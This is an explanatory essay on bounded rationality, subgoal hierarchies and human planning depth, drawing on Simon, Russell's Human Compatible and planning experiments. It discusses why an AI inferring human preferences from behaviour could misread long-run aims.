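# Bounded rationality and subgoals: why sensible people make choices that work against their long-run aims, and how an AI could misread them

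## Background: limited minds, nested goals and the attempt to infer what people want

Bounded rationality means making the best choices one can with limited time, information and computing power. Economists and psychologists developed the idea to correct theories in which people always pick the best option available, and it matters most for aims that take years. Someone who wants a secure old age cannot work out which of the thousands of things they might do today serves that aim best, because the consequences branch for decades. So people divide a large aim into nearer subgoals and work on the nearest one. This usually serves them well, but sometimes a sensible person works hard at a subgoal that sets back their long-run aims, and a stranger who watched them for an afternoon would misjudge what those aims are.

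In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that AI systems should start out unsure of what people want and learn it mainly from what people do. Any such system needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The simplest assumption, that people do whatever best serves their aims, is false. It is much less clear what should replace it, and how much of a person's long-run aims a system could then infer from short stretches of behaviour.

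### Herbert Simon and the option that is good enough

Economists of the mid-twentieth century built their theories around "economic man", an imaginary figure who knows the relevant facts about his surroundings, has a stable ranking of everything he might get, and can calculate which action takes him highest in that ranking. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon set out to replace this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity living creatures actually have. The term "bounded rationality" came two years later, in a collection of his papers.

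Simon described a decision using a set A of alternatives, a set S of possible outcomes, and a pay-off function V that gives each outcome s a value V(s). In one standard version of the classical theory, the chooser also knows the probability P_a(s) that each alternative a will lead to outcome s, and he picks the alternative with the highest expected value, the sum of V(s) × P_a(s) over all outcomes. To do this he needs a value for every outcome, including those he has never met, and he must be able to rank any two of them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations, or could, in situations of any complexity. He admitted that his own theory did not rest on much evidence either, since he drew on everyday observation, which he called "casual empiricism".

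Simon first simplified the set of alternatives. A person chooses only among the ones he has noticed, a subset of A that Simon called the "considered" alternatives, and the best option may lie outside it. The pay-off V can also be reduced to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, with the chooser examining options one at a time and stopping at the first that scores 1. In a companion paper of 1956, Simon asked how simple a creature's choice mechanisms could be and still produce the broad features of observed adaptive behaviour. He contrasted creatures that "satisfice" with creatures that "optimize". Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

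Simon's 1955 paper gives the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, even though any rational seller would rather have $25,000. Simon's answer to this objection was that the seller may never face the two offers side by side, because offers can come one after another and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In an appendix, Simon derived the best rule for that situation, which is to accept today's offer if it beats the price he could expect by waiting and choosing optimally on all the remaining days. The seller can calculate this threshold for each day by working backwards from the last, but only if he knows how likely each offer is on every later day.

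Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three he takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000. Working back from there, waiting is worth about $16,700 on day one, so the best rule is to turn down $15,000 that day. This rule brings in about $17,800 on average. A satisficer who takes the first offer of at least $15,000, or any offer on day three, averages about $17,200. He gives up some $560, or 3 per cent, but doesn't need to know the probabilities. If he took $15,000 on the first day, an observer who assumed he was optimising would conclude that he was in a hurry.

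A lot depends on the minimum he sets. If he accepted anything from $10,000 up, he would average only $15,000. Simon called this minimum the aspiration level and said it changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they aren't. A more persistent person may keep the same minimum and look for alternatives he had not considered.

Looking for a good enough option instead of the best one can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for any move that led to a clearly won position, whether or not it was the best, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than a hundred. This works because chess positions are often recognisably won, and the same short cut would do much worse in a game where they weren't. Whether a short cut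 is sensible therefore depends on where a person uses it. Simon later compared the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

### A student's evening

A goal is a state of affairs that someone is trying to bring about. Ines, a student, wants to spend her working life looking after people. This is her long-run objective, meaning what she would want from her life or a large part of it. To achieve it she plans to qualify as a nurse, which requires passing anatomy on Friday, so she has decided to finish the chapter on the heart tonight. Each of these steps is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that she adopted because reaching it should help with a larger one. She fills the kettle because coffee will keep her awake for the chapter. The whole structure, from her long-run objective down to actions such as filling the kettle, is a subgoal hierarchy.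 It lets her study without asking at every page whether nursing is the right career.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation. Ines's policy tonight might be to read while the chapter is unfinished, make coffee if her eyes close, and go to bed if there is no coffee left. The policy includes what she would do without coffee even if she turns out to have plenty, so it contains more than a record of what she did.

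A reward function is a rule that assigns each outcome or step a number for how much the agent wants it. For Ines's evening, it might assign 10 to a finished chapter and minus 1 to each hour of lost sleep. Different reward functions can produce the same policy. Ines would read the same pages in the same order if she didn't care about nursing and was studying only because she had promised her mother she would pass. The rewards for one evening also leave out almost everything she cares about over a lifetime. If she asked a household robot for the coffee, it would need to know many of those things, including that she doesn't want it to wake the whole house.

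Programmers usually write the reward function themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes one as "a meticulous description of some combination of goals" and reports Russell's view that nobody can list and correctly weight all the goals, subgoals, exceptions and caveats that belong in it. This difficulty has led to interest in having a program infer them.

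### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds, largely by trial and error, a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which computer scientists have studied since the late 1990s, infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In the probabilistic form, the observer starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a degree of belief in each. For each candidate, it works out what a person who wanted those things would probably do, compares that prediction with what the observed person did, and shifts belief towards the candidates whose predictions matched well.

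To make the predictions, the observer has to assume something about how well people choose. If it assumes perfect choice, a single slip is fatal, because the person's true reward function gave that action a probability of zero and the observer throws the right answer out. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

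P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options turns it into probabilities. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best one. The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of particles in a gas.

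Suppose that at nine o'clock Ines can read on, with value 2, or watch a series, with value 1. With β = 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so she reads with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73 per cent. With β = 3 she reads 95 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know her values considers two candidates, keen (reading 2, series 1) and reluctant (reading 1, series 2). The observer starts at even odds and assumes β = 1. After she reads for one evening, it gives "keen" a probability of 73 per cent, and after three such evenings, 95 per cent. If she watches the series on the fourth evening, the probability falls to 88 per cent. An observer that assumed perfect choice would by then have ruled out both candidates, because it would expect her to choose the option she valued more every evening.

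The formula therefore lets an observer infer what people want even when they slip. In this example, though, the observer has learnt only what Ines wants from her evenings, because both of its candidates concern chapters and television. It could add candidates about her career, but four nights at her desk would look much the same whether she wanted to be a nurse or to keep a promise to her mother, so it would have no grounds for preferring one to another.

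### Russell's argument from the size of a life

In three pages of *Human Compatible*, 232 to 234, Russell explains why this difficulty is general. He writes of "preferences" over future lives, and his "deeper, long-term preferences" correspond to what the student's case called a long-run objective. Set out as premises, his argument runs:

1. Nobody can optimise over a whole life, which contains about twenty trillion motor choices (page 232).
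2. People therefore live inside a nested hierarchy of "subroutines" and pursue near-term goals (page 233).
3. They do not consider options outside the subroutine they are in, even when those options are better (pages 233 and 234).
4. Behaviour is therefore direct evidence of near-term goals and only indirect evidence of long-term preferences.
5. An observer must therefore learn the hierarchy, and how the near-term goals in it relate to the deeper preferences (page 234).

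A subroutine is a self-contained piece of a program that does one job and then returns control to the code that called it. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly empirical claims about how much people can compute and how they decide. Premise 4 includes the philosophical claim that people have long-term preferences, which their behaviour can be evidence of. The last step is a conclusion about method, and it applies only to an observer that cares about those long-term preferences. For example, an advertiser who wants to predict a person's next purchase needs to infer only the near-term goal.

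Sending ten commands a second to each of the body's roughly 600 muscles for a hundred years would take about nineteen trillion commands, close to the figure of twenty trillion. To show what planning on that scale would involve, Russell imagines the fastest computer that the laws of physics allow, a billion trillion trillion times faster than any real one, listing every possible sequence of English words. In a year, it would get only as far as sequences of eleven words. Each extra word multiplies the list by the size of the vocabulary, so with 100,000 words to choose from, a machine 100,000 times faster could list sequences only one word longer.

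This vivid argument is about listing options, and there are other ways to find the best one. A road network contains far more routes between two distant towns than anyone could list, yet a navigation program quickly finds the shortest, because the length of a route is just the sum of its stretches. The number of options alone therefore does not establish premise 1. The case for it is that nobody knows all the options in a life, and the value of one choice depends on what comes before and after it. Even in chess and Go, where the rules are completely known, nobody has worked out perfect play. The premise looks safe given the comparison with those games, though the eleven words alone do not establish it.

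Russell's best-known example also comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Russell writes that Lee, in a game he lost, played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and that AlphaGo could in some cases detect this. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell pointed out that an observer who took Lee to be perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. That conclusion is plainly wrong, because Lee wanted to win but could not calculate the winning move.

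The Boltzmann formula partly helps the observer here, since it allows for slips. But it gives two equally bad mistakes the same probability, even if one can be refuted in two moves and the other only in forty. A champion almost never makes the first kind of mistake but can easily make the second. To interpret his moves correctly, the observer needs some idea of his planning depth, which is how many steps ahead he works out consequences before he acts.

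Premise 2, that people cope with their limits by nesting their goals, is a separate claim about human psychology and does not follow from premise 1. People who cannot optimise a life must use some short cut, but it could be habit or copying the neighbours. In these pages Russell supports the premise with an illustration that readers can check against their own day. As he types a sentence he thinks about how to continue it, and it never occurs to him to stop and take an online rap course, or to burn the house down for the insurance. In the Future of Life Institute interview he traced the nesting upwards. He was answering a question because he had agreed to do the podcast, and he had agreed because the host asked and because he had written a book, which he had further reasons for writing. He called this hierarchy of commitments the biggest way in which people depart from rationality, but also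 said that we could not behave successfully without it. One professor's introspection is weak evidence for a claim about everyone, so premise 2 needs the experimental work on how people break tasks into parts.

Premise 3 is close to what Simon formalized in 1955, a choice from only those alternatives a person considers, within a larger set. The idea of subroutines adds that people overlook some options because those options belong to another activity. Taken strictly, the premise is too strong, since Ines will leave her chapter if the smoke alarm goes off, and a bored student does sometimes ask herself whether she wants to be a nurse. It is more plausible as a claim about most moments than about all of them. The phrase "even when those options are better" also assumes a standard for what is better for the person. For Russell, that standard is the set of deeper preferences that premise 4 takes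 for granted.

Russell does not state premise 4 outright. He comes closest on page 236, where he says that simple choices between incompletely described options give "indirect evidence of underlying preferences" and do not constitute them. Some economists would disagree, because they hold that a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices, with nothing deeper for the choices to be evidence of. Russell answers with a thought experiment in which you watch films of two possible future lives and say which life you would rather have. He thinks that in many cases a clear preference would emerge, and that there is a fact about which film you would pick, based on who you are now, even though nobody can run the test. He is more cautious on page 233, where he refers to underlying preferences "to the extent that they exist". There is serious doubt about whether everyone has a long-run objective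 of this kind.

The word "direct" in premise 4 is also a little too strong. Winning the game was Lee Sedol's near-term goal, but an observer still needed to know something about his limits to infer it from his moves. Near-term goals are easier to infer because the evidence arrives sooner and there is more of it.

People do a version of what premise 5 describes every day. Russell suggests that they use their own minds to simulate other people's, reasoning that if I wanted that, I would do what she is doing, so she must want that. He wrote in 2019 that machines lack this advantage. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people did and why, so the handicap is probably smaller now. But a model could give a good account of why students make coffee at night and still not know why this student did.

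Asking people what they want does not reveal their whole hierarchy of goals, because a request usually states only one goal within it. According to the Future of Life Institute's show notes for the interview, Russell described the instruction to fetch coffee as "just a little local manifestation" of a much larger structure of preferences. The person would rather have coffee than not, but does not want an assistant to empty a bank account or cross three hundred miles of desert for it. In the interview itself, he recalled the Unix Consultant, a program that a colleague had built to help people with their computers. If a user asked it to make more space on the disk, deleting every file would satisfy the request. But the user wants the space for some larger plan, which probably depends on most of those files, so a helper that takes this into account will offer to empty the trash instead.

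## How far ahead people plan, and how this differs from impatience

Psychologists usually picture planning as a search through a decision tree. The present situation is the root, each available action is a branch, and each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that someone who makes N decisions in a row, with K options each time, faces K^N possible sequences. Eight decisions with ten options each make a hundred million. People stop searching long before the end of a tree that size, and the point where they stop is their planning depth.

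Consequences beyond that point can still affect the choice if the person has a quick estimate of their value. A chess player who looks three moves ahead, for example, judges at a glance whether the resulting position is good. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which people search forward to some depth and then rely on values learnt from experience for everything further on. Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, may never have worked out how tonight's chapter leads to a job in five years, but she will still open the book if studying has usually turned out well for her. Shallow planning therefore does little harm in familiar situations, where experience supplies good estimates. It is riskier in new situations, which include most of the big decisions in a person's life.

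### When more thought stops paying

Simon's satisficer stops searching at the first option that is good enough. The resource-rational account of planning gives a more exact stopping rule. A person should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the extra time and effort. On this view, planning is itself a series of decisions about which branch to look at next and when to stop and act.

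Testing this is difficult because planning happens in the head. Many planning strategies can lead to the same decision, as *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* points out, and people's own accounts of how they planned can be incomplete or wrong. Psychologists have therefore built a task that makes some of the planning observable. A participant steers a cartoon spider outwards from the centre of a web and collects the gains and losses on its route. Each amount stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and every click carries a penalty. The penalty is a small fee in the version that *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* describes, and a three-second wait in some other experiments. The clicks record which amounts the participant looked at, in what order, and when they stopped looking.

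In one version, a route has three locations, each of which holds −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. Suppose a participant has uncovered one whole route, worth 10 points, and the first two locations of another, which add up to 5. No other route is worth considering. If he clicks on the last location, the second route will turn out to be worth −5, 0, 10 or 15, and only 15 would beat the 10 he already has. The click therefore has a one-in-four chance of gaining him 5 points, an average gain of 1.25, and he should make it if he minds the three-second wait less than losing 1.25 points. If the finished route were worth 15, the click could not improve his choice, and he should stop at once.

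In 2022, experimenters worked out the best clicking strategy for this web and compared it with what 95 people did over 25 rounds. The web had eight routes, but a person could uncover its locations in more than 2.7 billion orders. On average, participants earned 4.94 points a round more than they would have by clicking at random, and only 0.92 points less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks. About 82 per cent of their clicks went to a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, compared with 52 per cent for random clicking. The best strategy described 45 participants most closely, and simpler rules that always explore the most promising route did so for another 41.

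A second experiment, with 298 people, tested whether they would look further ahead when doing so helped. Each web had four routes of five steps. In one condition, every location held 1 or −1 except the last on each route, which held 20 or −40. People who could not look beyond the first few steps would have done badly, but the participants kept clicking through the small amounts to the end. In a third experiment, 291 people could click on any location at any time. Where the amounts grew with distance, they most often began at the far end. Where distance made no difference to the amounts, they preferred to work forwards from the start. About 92 per cent of their clicks in that case went to a location whose predecessor they had already uncovered, compared with 76 per cent under the best strategy, though this bias did little harm to their results.

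These participants had advantages people rarely have outside a laboratory. The instructions told them where the large amounts could be, they saw their score after every round, and everything they uncovered stayed on the screen. People can evidently look further ahead when they know the important consequences come later, but a student choosing a career often doesn't know that.

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) found similar flexibility in a task without clicks. Participants traced a path with one finger across a grid on a phone, and had 60 seconds to collect every gem without passing through the same point twice. In some of the 90 problems, a player could succeed by going to the nearest gem each time. In the hardest, anyone who planned fewer than eight gems ahead would reach a dead end. The experimenters wrote eight versions of a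 planning program that differed only in how many gems ahead they planned, and compared each with the path people took before they first turned back. For every group of problems, the version that best matched people's paths had the minimum planning depth those problems required.

It is less clear how people knew what depth a problem required, since they would have to look ahead to discover that the nearest gem was a trap. Perhaps they extended their plans until they found a path that worked. The analysis also covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the problems, and they may have been keener on puzzles than the rest. Eluchans and colleagues add that planning depth has no single definition. They counted gems, whereas other researchers count moves, so figures from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

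### Practice, and a dispute about beginners

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of practice using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search exhaustively. The researchers wrote a program meant to play as people do. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising continuations, drops the weak ones and occasionally overlooks a pattern. They adjusted the program's settings for each player until it predicted that player's moves as well as possible. They then measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the program's search tree.

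In a first group of 40 players, the program correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. Thirty other people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 people who played on a phone app in their own time, depth rose by nearly one move over a hundred games.

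When the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. The fitted program suggests this was because they also overlooked more patterns.

The depth estimates of four to six moves are higher than what players said about their own thinking. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out, and that their program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they let it stop sooner, the estimates fell but depth still increased with practice, so that increase is better established than any particular number of moves.

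Researchers have long disputed how much of expertise comes from looking further ahead and how much from pattern recognition. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, discuss the four-in-a-row results as a contribution to this dispute. Kuperwajs and colleagues review the evidence from chess, which is mixed. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how far ahead strong and weak players looked. In later experiments, players had to count backwards while choosing a move, which disrupts search but should not affect pattern recognition. This hurt experts more than novices. Both explanations could be right. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret their own results to mean that people who recognise patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

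Newer work suggests that beginners hardly search at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Before playing, 238 people judged how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. A program that looks one step ahead and simulates about six quick games accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in these judgements, which is about as much as any program could, given how much people disagreed with one another. A program that searches about five moves deep accounted for 65 per cent. The deeper program also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so depth was not the only difference. But changing only the one-step program's depth also made it match people less well.

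Planning one step ahead seems hard to reconcile with planning four to six. But the people in the four-in-a-row experiments had some practice, while Collins and colleagues asked for judgements about games that nobody had yet played, and the two groups of researchers measured depth differently. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) treats the findings as compatible. It describes flat simulation as sensible for novices, because it is fairly accurate and takes little effort, and deeper planning as coming with expertise. The paper is mainly about language models, whose written reasoning in a game looked like an expert's deep search although shallow evaluation drove their moves. What people say when thinking aloud might similarly mislead researchers about how they plan.

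### Turning back at a loss

People plan further ahead along some branches than others. Abandoning a branch early because it looks unpromising is called pruning, and *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) showed that people sometimes prune branches they would do better to explore. The 46 volunteers learnt a map of six locations, each with two exits, and then planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much money as they could. Each move brought a fixed gain of 20 or 140 pence, or a fixed loss. The small loss was 20 pence, and the large loss was 70 pence for 15 volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15. Before the main task, everyone had to reach set targets on the map in nine attempts out of ten, so they knew where each move led.

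On some routes, a gain of 140 pence lay behind the large loss. Volunteers whose large loss was 70 pence came out 70 pence ahead if they went through it and collected the gain. For volunteers whose large loss was 140 pence, the loss and gain cancelled out, and an equally good route that avoided the loss was always available. Pruning at the large loss therefore cost the 140-pence group nothing and the 70-pence group a good deal. If people pruned only when it was sensible, the 70-pence group should have pruned less.

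Huys and colleagues fitted a series of mathematical models to the choices. One model had separate probabilities of pruning, or ending the search, after a large loss and after any other move. Pruning was more likely after a large loss in 40 of the 46 volunteers, and its probability after such a loss did not differ reliably between the groups. With three moves to plan, volunteers whose best route went through the large loss took it and reached the gain behind it, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

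The evidence of pruning remained after allowing for the volunteers' dislike of losing money, which led them to weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, all mild, also pruned more after large losses. This correlation comes from one small sample, but it suggests that how far a person looks down an unpleasant branch may vary with their state of mind.

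Huys and colleagues regard this pruning as a reflex because it persisted even when it cost people money. That is hard to reconcile with the spider experiments, where people adapted their search to the web in front of them. A defender of the resource-rational account could reply that turning back at a large loss is a good rule in most of life, and that people cannot unlearn it in a 90-minute session. The experiment doesn't settle this, but it does show that someone can miss a gain they wanted, on a map they knew, because they stopped thinking one step too early.

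### Four now or ten later

Suppose option A gives a reward of 4 now, and option B gives nothing now and 10 two steps later. A person who looks only at the present and the next step compares 4 with nothing and takes A. Another person looks at all three steps but gives a reward less weight the later it arrives, which is called discounting. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.6, B is worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6 to her, so she also takes A. She considered the 10 and still preferred the 4, whereas the first person didn't look far enough ahead to see the 10.

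If B is raised to 100, the discounter values it at 36 and switches to B. The shallow planner still compares 4 with nothing and stays with A, and would stay even if B were worth a million. If B is returned to 10 and that amount is displayed next to the 4, the shallow planner no longer has to search for it and switches to B. The discounter had already taken the 10 into account, so she keeps A.

The difference is this clear only because the shallow planner always stops at the same point. Huys and colleagues also considered a person who may stop at any step, with the same probability each time. If that probability is 0.4, he continues past each step with probability 0.6 and reaches B's payoff 36 per cent of the time. If he chose by averaging over many searches, he would give the payoff a weight of 0.36, exactly as the discounter does, and his choices would be indistinguishable from hers. But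 if he searched only once before each choice, he would take B 36 per cent of the time, whether it paid 10 or 100.

A discounting formula can therefore fit a person's choices well even if the person isn't impatient. In the pruning experiment, for example, a formula that gave less weight to later moves predicted the volunteers' choices better than one that assumed they planned to the end. But the volunteers received all their winnings after the session, so they had no reason to prefer money from the early moves.

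A more general test is possible because planning depth counts steps, while impatience, in the ordinary sense, concerns time. A chess player who walks into a trap may lose her queen eight moves later but only ten minutes later, so impatience is a poor explanation for her mistake. A worker who turns down a pension he could join with one signature may be giving up money that is thirty years away but easy to foresee. An experimenter can vary the number of steps and the length of the delay separately.

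Offering the choice well in advance also helps distinguish shallow planning from impatience. If both options move ten steps into the future, a person who discounts by a fixed factor per step still prefers A, because both values shrink in the same proportion. Many people instead prefer the larger reward while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it is immediately available. Economists describe this with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides a reward by one plus the delay. When A is immediate, it is worth 4 and B is worth 10/3, or 3.3. Ten steps earlier, A is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and B is worth 10/13, or 0.77. The shallow planner can't see either payoff from that distance, so they have no preference until they can see A, and then they take it.

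Three other explanations for taking A don't involve depth or discounting. The person may take A out of habit, not know that B pays anything, or choose A by mistake. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5, someone who values the options at 4 and 10 still takes A about one time in twenty. The table shows what each kind of person would do after a change to the original choice. It assumes that everyone sees a change to A but nobody announces the rise in B to 100, so only someone who looks far enough ahead and knows the payoffs takes that rise into account.

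| Reason for taking A | B raised to 100 | B's 10 displayed next to A | A cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only one step ahead | A | B | No preference |
| Discounts by 0.6 a step | B | A | B |
| Habit | A at first | A at first | A at first |
| Does not know that B pays | A | B | No preference |
| Random slip | B almost always | B usually | B usually |

Huys and colleagues observed something close to the habit in the table. One exit from a location on their map cost 20 pence but led to the gain of 140, and volunteers with two or more moves left rightly took it about 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the gain, and the other exit would have paid them 20 pence. They still took the losing exit about 40 per cent of the time. Since nothing came after that move, neither shallow planning nor discounting can explain the mistake. The researchers explain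 it by saying the location had become attractive through the rewards that usually followed it.

The shallow planner and the person who doesn't know that B leads to a reward behave identically in all three tests, so the experimenter has to question them to tell them apart. If the experimenter asks what happens two steps after B, the shallow planner can work out the answer from what he knows, but the other person can't. The experimenter has to ask after the choice, because asking earlier would make the shallow planner look further ahead.

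## Why people use subgoals and what it costs them

Someone who can plan only four steps ahead can still follow an eight-step route if they know a place halfway along it and make reaching that place a subgoal. Suppose every step offers three options. A full search of the eight steps compares 3^8 = 6,561 paths. Searching from the start to the halfway point, and then from there to the goal, covers 3^4 = 81 paths each time, or 162 in all, which is about a fortieth as many.

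The saving depends on already knowing a good halfway point. If the person has to try out candidates, each one adds another 162 paths, and by the forty-first they have done more work than a full search. The figure of 6,561 also exaggerates the benefit, because many paths run through the same places and a searcher with a good memory need not examine a place twice. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, counted the squares that such a search visits on a small grid. It visited 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best single subgoal. When the search also used a rough sense of direction, it visited 28 without a subgoal and 13 with one. We would expect a saving of about half in open country, because the search spreads in every direction and the area it covers grows with the square of the distance. Two searches of half the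 distance therefore cover a quarter of the area each.

Subgoals also reduce the load on memory. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) simulated planners that tended to lose their place in long sequences of actions. Those that planned from subgoal to subgoal could succeed where step-by-step planners failed outright. Planning this way also helps people when they cannot foresee every step. A chess player may have a good idea of her chances against an opponent without being able to predict the moves, and Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, can make plans that depend on passing it without knowing the questions.

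### Which subgoals are worth having

A person walking from work to a post office they rarely visit might first head to a café they know well, because the way from there is easy to work out. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a theory of which subgoals a person should have. The theory has three levels: planning the steps to one subgoal, choosing a sequence of subgoals for one errand, and choosing a set of subgoals that works for many errands.

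Planning the steps from a place s to a subgoal z produces a plan of a certain length and takes a certain amount of thinking time. The value of heading for z is

R(s, z) = expected value of (− length of the plan − thinking time)

Both terms are negative because less walking and less thinking are better, and a unit of thinking counts as much as a step of walking. The formula uses an expected value because some search methods are partly random.

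To choose a sequence of subgoals on the way to a goal g, the person picks the next one so as to maximise the value of the whole remaining journey:

V_Z(s, g) = max over z of [R(s, z) + V_Z(z, g)], with V_Z(g, g) = 0

Here z can be any subgoal in the set Z, or the goal itself. The formula is recursive, so the value of being at work is the cost of getting to the next subgoal plus the value of being there, and so on until the person reaches the goal, where no costs remain.

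Suppose the direct route to the post office is 10 steps long but takes 25 units of thought to find, so its value is −35. The café is 5 steps away and takes 3 units of thought to find. From there, the post office is 7 steps away and takes 6 more units. Going via the café has a value of −8 − 13 = −21, so the person should go that way, even though they will walk 12 steps instead of 10. An observer who counted only steps would call this a mistake.

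The set of subgoals has to serve for all the errands that a person might run, so its value is an average over them:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) × V_Z(s, g)

The sum runs over every pair of start and goal, and p(s, g) is how often that errand comes up. The best set has the highest V(Z). In the 2020 paper's example, a downtown train station makes a good subgoal because it lies on or near many routes, while a friend's house on the far side of town does not because it is useful only for visiting the friend.

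These equations include the effort of planning a route to each subgoal but not the effort of choosing among subgoals. Taken literally, they never penalize adding another subgoal, even though a person would find it hard to choose among forty possible halfway points. To make predictions, Correa and colleagues scored each place as if it were the only subgoal available. The theory is therefore better at explaining which subgoals people choose than how many they have.

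The value of a subgoal also depends on how the person searches. A subgoal makes things worse for someone who wanders at random until they happen on the goal, because they would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

### Where people put their subgoals

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, had already proposed a different standard, in which the best way to divide up a set of tasks is the one that gives the shortest description of all the solutions. A person who has learnt a routine for getting to the north door can reuse it for every destination beyond that door instead of storing the same steps again for each one. The researchers prove that this division also minimises the average number of attempts (a geometric mean) that a learner needs to find a solution by trial and error.

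They illustrated the point with a program that learnt to cross four connected rooms. When they gave it routines for reaching the doorways, it found the shortest route much sooner than a program without subgoals. When they gave it routines for reaching certain corners instead, it learnt much more slowly than the program without subgoals, so having subgoals is not an advantage in itself.

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people find good subgoals. Forty participants learnt which locations in a small town were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. The town had ten locations, each with exactly three neighbours, in two clusters joined by a single link. Before making deliveries between random locations, participants chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, their first choice was one of the two locations at the link 4.4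 times as often as it was one of the others.

Two smaller experiments left out the bus stop and used a town in which a single location joined the two halves. In one, ten participants named locations on the shortest route between two points, in any order, and tended to name the joining location first. In the other, 21 different participants judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route, and answered faster when it was the joining location. People seem to think of the joining location first and fill in the rest of the route later.

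In 2020, Correa and colleagues applied an early version of their theory to the same towns. It identified the joining location in the later experiments, but it implied that no subgoal would make planning easier in the bus-stop town. They suggested that choosing a bus stop may be a different kind of decision from choosing a subgoal, which is plausible, since a bus stop changes how people can travel. But the early version assumed a search that remembers every place it has visited. For the 2023 version, they also tried a search that uses less memory and examines all routes of one step, then all routes of two steps, and so on. With that search, the theory does favour the locations at the link. The conflict between the theory and the bus-stop results therefore depended on an assumption about how people search, which the experiment had not measured.

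Towns with an obvious crossing point are poor tests because nearly every theory predicts that people will choose it. For a harder test, Correa and colleagues listed all 11,117 ways of connecting eight locations so that each can be reached from every other. They drew 30 at random from the 1,676 that suited their experiment. They recruited 952 participants online and kept the 806 who navigated efficiently enough, leaving 21 to 30 per layout.

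Each participant saw eight icons in a circle. Their positions were random, so they gave no clue to distance, and during a journey the screen showed only the connections from the current location. Participants made 30 journeys between locations that were not directly connected. Short journeys in between evened out how often they visited each location, so that participants could not simply name the one they had seen most. They used 36 per cent more moves than necessary in the first half of training and 20 per cent more in the second half.

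The researchers then asked participants about ten journeys in two ways. In one, participants planned the journey and chose a location they would visit along the way. In the other, they chose the location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none. Finally, they chose a location for instant teleportation. Across locations, the answers to the two journey questions correlated almost perfectly (0.98). The teleportation answers correlated less strongly with both (0.58), which lends some support to the idea that the bus stops measured something else, though each participant answered the teleportation question only once.

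Among the theories that derive subgoals from a principle, the planning-cost theory with the low-memory search predicted people's choices best on all three questions. It did better than the theory of Solway and colleagues and the one in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov and colleagues, 2020), in which people group places that have many connections to each other and few to places outside the group. The comparison may be a little unfair to these two theories, because they divide a map into regions and Correa and colleagues had to decide which places on the borders should count as subgoals.

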